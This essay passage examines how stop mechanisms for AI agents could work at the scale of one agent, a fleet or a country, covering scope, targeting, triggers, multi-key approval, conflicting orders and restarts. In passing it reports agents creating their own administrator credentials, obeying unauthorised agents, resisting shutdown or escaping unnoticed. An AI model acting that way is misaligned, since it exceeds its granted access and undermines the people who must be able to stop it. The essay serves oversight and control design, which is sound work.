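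Factory standards also assume that a machine won't interfere with its own stop button. Operators of process plants have already had to question this assumption, because software controls their emergency shutdowns. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. People carried out that attack, but a capable AI agent could attempt something similar if its credentials gave it access to the stop controls.

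## Can one stop mechanism serve every scale?

Factories, railways and stock exchanges all ended up with several kinds of stop control, operated by different people. Some legislators would like something simpler for AI. Representative Tom Kean Jr. named his House bill the AI Emergency Button Act. A week before he introduced it, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

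A single mechanism would be simpler for staff, who would learn one interface and practise one drill. If the same control could halt one agent, a fleet or a whole service, staff would not lose time working out which level a fault belonged to, or let it continue because they assumed that colleagues at another level were dealing with it. Knight Capital's technicians had no procedure for halting their router, and almost any general stop control would have helped them.

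*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical framework for agents, with a stop mechanism that comes close to serving every scale. Each agent acts on authority that somebody has delegated to it. When that person revokes the authority, the system also cancels every credential derived from it. If the furniture shop revoked its purchasing agent's authority, the two sub-agents would lose their access too. If it revoked the authority behind the whole fleet, all four hundred agents would lose theirs. The command is the same each time, and the issuer sets its scope by choosing which authority to revoke.

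This would be a good way to stop agents that one organisation runs, but it works only on systems that check these credentials. In July OpenAI's agents made their own administrator credentials and took instructions from other agents that had no authority to issue them. Somebody who runs downloaded weights at home may not be in any chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* also cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who observes that ending an agent's work may be impractical where stopping would cause large losses or where the agent can resist.

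A mechanism for every scale would have to handle five problems: choosing the scope, addressing the target, setting the trigger, preventing misuse and restarting.

### How many copies should stop?

Suppose agent 212 has failed and someone has halted it. The operator now has to decide whether to stop the others. The rule below is an original illustration, not one that a company or regulator has adopted. It uses three quantities:

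- *q* is the chance that every copy has the fault seen in the first one;
- *h* is the harm that a faulty copy does in an hour;
- *c* is the value lost in an hour when a copy stops.

Stopping one more copy for an hour costs *c* and prevents *qh* of harm on average, where *q* is the probability that the copy is faulty and *h* is the harm a faulty copy does in an hour. A fleet-wide stop is therefore worthwhile when *q* is greater than *c*/*h*. If *h* is $50,000 and *c* is $500, the threshold is 1%. For a refund agent that wastes $400 an hour when faulty and is worth $20 an hour when healthy, it is 5%. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of copies, because each one adds the same expected harm and the same cost.

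Copies in a fleet usually share their weights and instructions, so *q* will often be well above these thresholds. The operator should then stop the fleet first and investigate afterwards. If tests show that the fault was specific to one conversation, *q* drops below *c*/*h* and the other copies can restart.

*h* should be the average harm from a copy that has the flaw. The easiest mistake is to use the harm done by the copy that was caught. If all four hundred copies have a flaw that causes $50,000 of damage an hour, but only in one copy at a time, the average is $125 per copy. Stopping each copy costs $500, so a fleet-wide stop would cost more than it saved even if it were certain that every copy had the flaw. A stop may also prevent only part of the harm. If half of the harm continues because the agent program switches to another model, the threshold doubles.

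The rule fails for a whole country, mainly because *c* doesn't stay constant. When one shop loses its agents, its staff can answer customers themselves, or the customers can go elsewhere. When every shop, bank and hospital loses them at once, there are few spare staff and no unaffected competitors. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same frontier models, which puts them at greater risk.

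Suppose the hourly loss per copy is $20 × (1 + *n*/100,000), where *n* is the number of copies stopped together. This invented formula illustrates losses that grow faster than the number of copies. A faulty copy still causes $400 of harm an hour.

| Copies stopped together | Average loss per copy per hour | Total loss per hour | *q* must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | About $20 | About $8,000 | 5% |
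| 100,000 | $40 | $4 million | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | $220 | $220 million | 55% |
| 2,000,000 | $420 | $840 million | 105%, which is impossible |

The chance of a shared fault also falls at national scale, since the country's agents run on different models and programs. But harm can also grow faster than the number of copies. Agents that cooperate, as OpenAI's did in July, may do damage together that none could do alone. An official facing such an attack might be right to order a very broad stop, but she couldn't work that out by multiplying the harm from one copy by the number of copies.

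It might be easier to halt whatever the agents are attacking than to halt the agents. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists "circuit breakers" for power grids, stock markets and supply chains among its emergency measures, because AI systems could set off cascading failures in them. Stock exchanges already halt trading without first finding out whose software caused a fall.

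### What can the executor single out?

A stop order has to reach the issuer's whole target and nothing else. In practice, it reaches the smallest group that contains the whole target and that the executor can single out. Stopping the rest of that group is overreach. In June, Commerce targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so the order in effect covered all users.

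Suppose the furniture shop gives each group of 20 agents one shared key. An order to stop agent 212 then stops 20 agents, and an order to stop three agents in different groups stops 60. However the order is worded, the shop can stop one agent alone only if it gave that agent its own key before the emergency. SC Media's *A 'kill switch' law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* blames the recent break-ins by AI models on agents having more access than anyone intended, and similarly recommends that every agent have its own verifiable identity.

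An issuer can often choose among executors, and the most powerful one is seldom the best choice because it may have to stop more than the issuer intends. The shop may be able to stop a single agent, while the developer may only be able to suspend the shop's whole account, and the data centre may only be able to shut down a whole rack of servers.

A stop order sometimes cannot reach every place where its target runs. British members of Parliament have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, as a last resort. According to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, the government has not endorsed the amendment, and such a power could work against a system concentrated in Britain. But financial firms design their software to survive the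 loss of a data centre, so traffic may move to another region. The order could then cut off unrelated customers in the building while the target kept running abroad.

A-Team Insight favours stopping only the dangerous workload, which requires an inventory of AI systems and a map of what depends on them. Without those, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and disabling far more than they want to.

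The agent program is the hardest part to reach with a stop order. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that it may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, can run anywhere, and can replace a model that stops responding with a competitor's. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. He is probably right, but most stops don't need a guarantee. An agent can't move a bank's money once its credentials for the bank stop working, whichever model it uses. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that a stop in a single building "could be trivially easy", which is a good reason to keep the most dangerous systems in few buildings.

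### One alarm, different consequences

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one healthy agent in a thousand each day. The furniture shop would get a false alarm every two and a half days on average. Hardly anyone would notice if each alarm paused one agent for ten minutes, but halting the whole fleet each time would shut down the shop's customer service two or three times a week. A developer whose customers run a million agents would get about 1,000 false alarms a day, so it couldn't shut down the service for each one.

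The larger operator has an advantage because it can watch for a change in the total. If false alarms are independent, a daily average of 1,000 would normally vary by about 32 in either direction, so a day with 1,200 would be strong evidence that something had changed. The shop could not detect the same 20% rise, from 0.4 alarms a day to 0.48, in a single day. But a bad update to the monitor could also produce 1,200 alarms, so the developer should rule that out before it cuts off every customer.

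SC Media recommends that companies revoke an agent's access automatically as soon as its behaviour breaks policy. That is sensible for a single agent, because stopping it by mistake does little harm compared with what a delay may do. Before a whole service is stopped, somebody should look at the evidence, and a stop order covering a country needs more than one kind of evidence.

Someone must also decide whether a trigger has been met. Perez finds that the law often leaves this to the company that would have to stop. Only two of the risk-based triggers he found, South Korea's and the one in Vietnam's transitional rules, don't depend on the company. He sees a partial answer in controls that require regular permission to continue, such as chip licences. These make stopping the default, but their value still depends on who renews the permission and on what evidence.

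No stop mechanism works until someone notices the problem. Marlin, a commentator quoted in Computer Weekly, calls detection "the real bottleneck" and says nobody has defined what happens when a false alarm shuts down something critical.

### One key or three

A switch that can stop everything is also a target for criminals. Marlin warns that they could steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. A commentary in CyberScoop compares the switch to the Clipper chip, which had a back door that outsiders could also exploit. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, because Clipper put private messages at risk. A stolen stop switch would mainly threaten people who depend on the service.

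One defence is to divide the power among several key holders. Suppose there are five, each with a 1% chance per year of giving or approving a wrongful order through mistake, malice or a stolen key. Suppose also that each has a 90% chance of being reachable in a real emergency.

If any one of the five holders can order a stop, the yearly chance of a wrongful stop is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The stop fails only if all five are out of reach, a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If three must agree, the chance of a wrongful stop falls to about 0.001%, but the chance of failing to stop rises to 0.86%, the probability that three or more holders are out of reach.

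| Holders who must agree | Wrongful stop, per year | Failure to stop, per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Any two of five | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.86% |

Requiring two holders to approve a stop removes most of the risk of both wrongful stops and failures to stop. Suppose a real emergency comes once in ten years. Requiring a third holder is then worthwhile only if a wrongful stop would do at least about 80% as much harm as a failure to stop. Letting one holder act alone is best only if a wrongful stop would do less than about a thousandth as much harm. A ten-minute pause of one agent could easily meet that condition, but a national shutdown hardly could, so the same approval rule can't be right for both.

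All these figures depend on the holders making mistakes and losing contact independently of one another. But one forged report could mislead all five, and one network failure could cut them all off. If the yearly chance of something misleading all five is 0.5%, the chance of a wrongful stop under the three-holder rule rises from 0.001% to about 0.5%. If a network failure isolates all the holders in 1% of emergencies, even the rule that lets any one holder act alone fails 1% of the time. Choosing holders from different organisations helps, as does giving them different sources of information and at least one means of contact that doesn't depend on the internet.

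Extra keys also give little protection against a government that misuses its power while following the proper procedure. If all five keyholders work for the same administration, they may well approve the same bad order. Review by an independent court would do more than a third official's signature to address the fear of abuse that Adam Thierer raised in *Reason*.

### When one order says stop and another says run

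An agent needs its program, model, credentials and servers to run. Anyone who controls just one of these can normally halt the agent, but can't keep it running without the others. So a stop already tends to prevail over an order to run, whether or not the law requires it.

This is a good rule for the first few minutes, since a wrong pause is usually easier to correct than a wrong payment, but it gives everyone a veto. If five bodies can each stop a system and each has a 1% yearly chance of doing so wrongly, the yearly chance of at least one wrongful stop is again 4.9%. Each body's veto should therefore cover only its own scope. The furniture shop may stop its own fleet even if the developer objects, and France may stop use in France even if the US government objects. If a French order automatically prevailed in Ohio too, every government would have a worldwide veto.

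Some orders require an AI system to run. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic keep supplying Claude, and a court might order a developer to restore service to a customer it had cut off unlawfully. Such an order should override a stop only when someone with authority has considered the reason for the stop, and preferably only for functions the law has listed beforehand, such as keeping a ventilator working. The people who carry out the order also need a way to run those functions without turning everything else back on.

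Two stop orders can also conflict. A court may order a company to delete a model while an investigator has ordered it to preserve the weights. The company should suspend the model and keep the weights until the court and the investigator resolve the conflict, because it can still delete them later.

### Who may switch it back on?

The body that ordered a stop should normally be the one to lift it, unless a court overrules it. Maintenance crews use a physical version of this rule. Each worker puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch, and the machine can't start until the last padlock comes off. If a worker has gone home without removing hers, American rules let the employer remove it only after checking that she has left the site and trying to contact her.

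For AI, this means a company can't lift a regulator's stop. If the regulator lifts it, the company doesn't have to restart the system, since the company may know of another fault. Inside a company, a manager should be able to lift an employee's stop after hearing the reason for it.

A stop order with no expiry date is a problem when an official has no strong reason to reopen the case. Perez would have emergency orders expire after a short period unless the issuer shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. But if an official forgets to renew an order, a dangerous system could restart without repairs. Whether an order expires, and how quickly, should probably depend on its scale. Keeping Agent 212 off for a year does almost no harm, so its stop order needs no expiry date. An order that covers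 a country's hospitals does more harm every day, so it should expire quickly unless someone justifies keeping it.

The evidence needed for a restart changes with scale too. Suppose the shop repairs its refund agents and tries four of them before restarting the rest. If the fault still occurred in 1% of conversations, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300, so 300 clean conversations are fairly good evidence that the repair worked. For a service where a fault in one conversation in a million would be serious, the same confidence requires about three million clean conversations. The developer also has to know that the test conversations resemble the ones that caused the fault.

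Somebody has to judge that evidence. The developer knows most about the model but wants to sell it, and the regulator may lack the skill. Between 2027 and 2030, a Connecticut state department will be able to approve up to five independent organisations to assess whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Perez notes that companies can choose whether to take part and that the organisations can't demand access from companies that decline. The organisations also have no role in restarting a stopped system, although they would be well suited to certifying repairs.

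While a system is stopped, the people who depend on it need an alternative. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to maintain a defined minimum of service, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. He finds no such duty in current law on continuity of service or in AI law. The authority that orders the stop would also need a plan for working without the systems it had switched off.

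A fallback can also defeat the stop. Moving the work to another company's model makes sense if the fault is in the model, but if the fault is in the agent program, the faulty program keeps running with a new model. The safer fallback for the furniture shop is a simple page where customers can look up deliveries and leave refund requests for a human.

### A single switch or Perez's layers

Perez sets out his alternative to the kill switch in two layers. The first is there to make sure that somebody can stop a dangerous system:

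- Every party that controls a place where a stop can happen would have to maintain the means to carry it out and use them when ordered.
- A public agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity, in order to avert serious and imminent harm.
- All the companies whose cooperation a stop requires would be bound by a plan written before the system goes into use.
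- Companies that use AI, and outside evaluators, would get access to more of the developer's evidence. A credible warning from a company using the system would oblige the authority to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

The second layer assumes that some stops will fail. Machines that an agent controls would need a manual stop that anyone present could use. Important actions would wait a while before becoming irreversible, and essential records would be kept where the agent can't change them. The minimum-service duty is also part of this layer.

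The best argument for a single switch is that somebody would clearly be responsible for it. In July the warning signs at OpenAI reached different people, and Hugging Face didn't know whom to contact. One authority with one number to call could rehearse with the same companies every year, and after an incident everyone would know who had failed to act. Perez's own analysis partly supports this argument. He warns that a single authority would have to keep in contact with every site, decide the order of the interventions and verify each one, but he thinks that splitting the power among several agencies makes this harder.

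Layered stop mechanisms work better than a single one when a stop fails or is misused. If the developer can't be reached, a gateway may still block the agent, and a thief who steals the shop's controls can't use them to switch off the bank's AI. The issuer of a stop order is also more likely to find a control that closely matches the target. According to the CSET explainer, stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require combining broader interventions, with more coordination.

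The layered proposal would have to bind every company involved, but agents find new partners while they work. When the shop's agent first contacts a courier's agent, the two companies may never have heard of each other. The United States also has no agency with general oversight of AI systems to give the orders. Every additional control must itself be guarded, and Perez warns that more authorised issuers create more chances for impostors. He wants the checks on an order to work independently of the agent, which should not get to decide whether a valid order applies to it.

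A government could combine the two approaches, because the case for a single switch is mostly about who coordinates a stop, while the case for layers mostly concerns how to carry one out. One office could receive alarms and send orders, while different companies operate the controls and the number of approvals rises with the scope of the stop. That would keep the single drill and the single telephone number, but it would not be a single button, because the office would still have to choose a target, an executor and a restart condition each time.

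The delay before irreversible actions may be the most useful part of Perez's proposal, because it helps at any scale and doesn't require anyone to choose the right scope in a hurry. The head buyer could cancel the €18,000 payment at two o'clock only because the bank wasn't going to send it until five. But delays are a nuisance when nothing is wrong, and can be dangerous when, for example, a hospital urgently needs a drug. Perez would limit them to actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.
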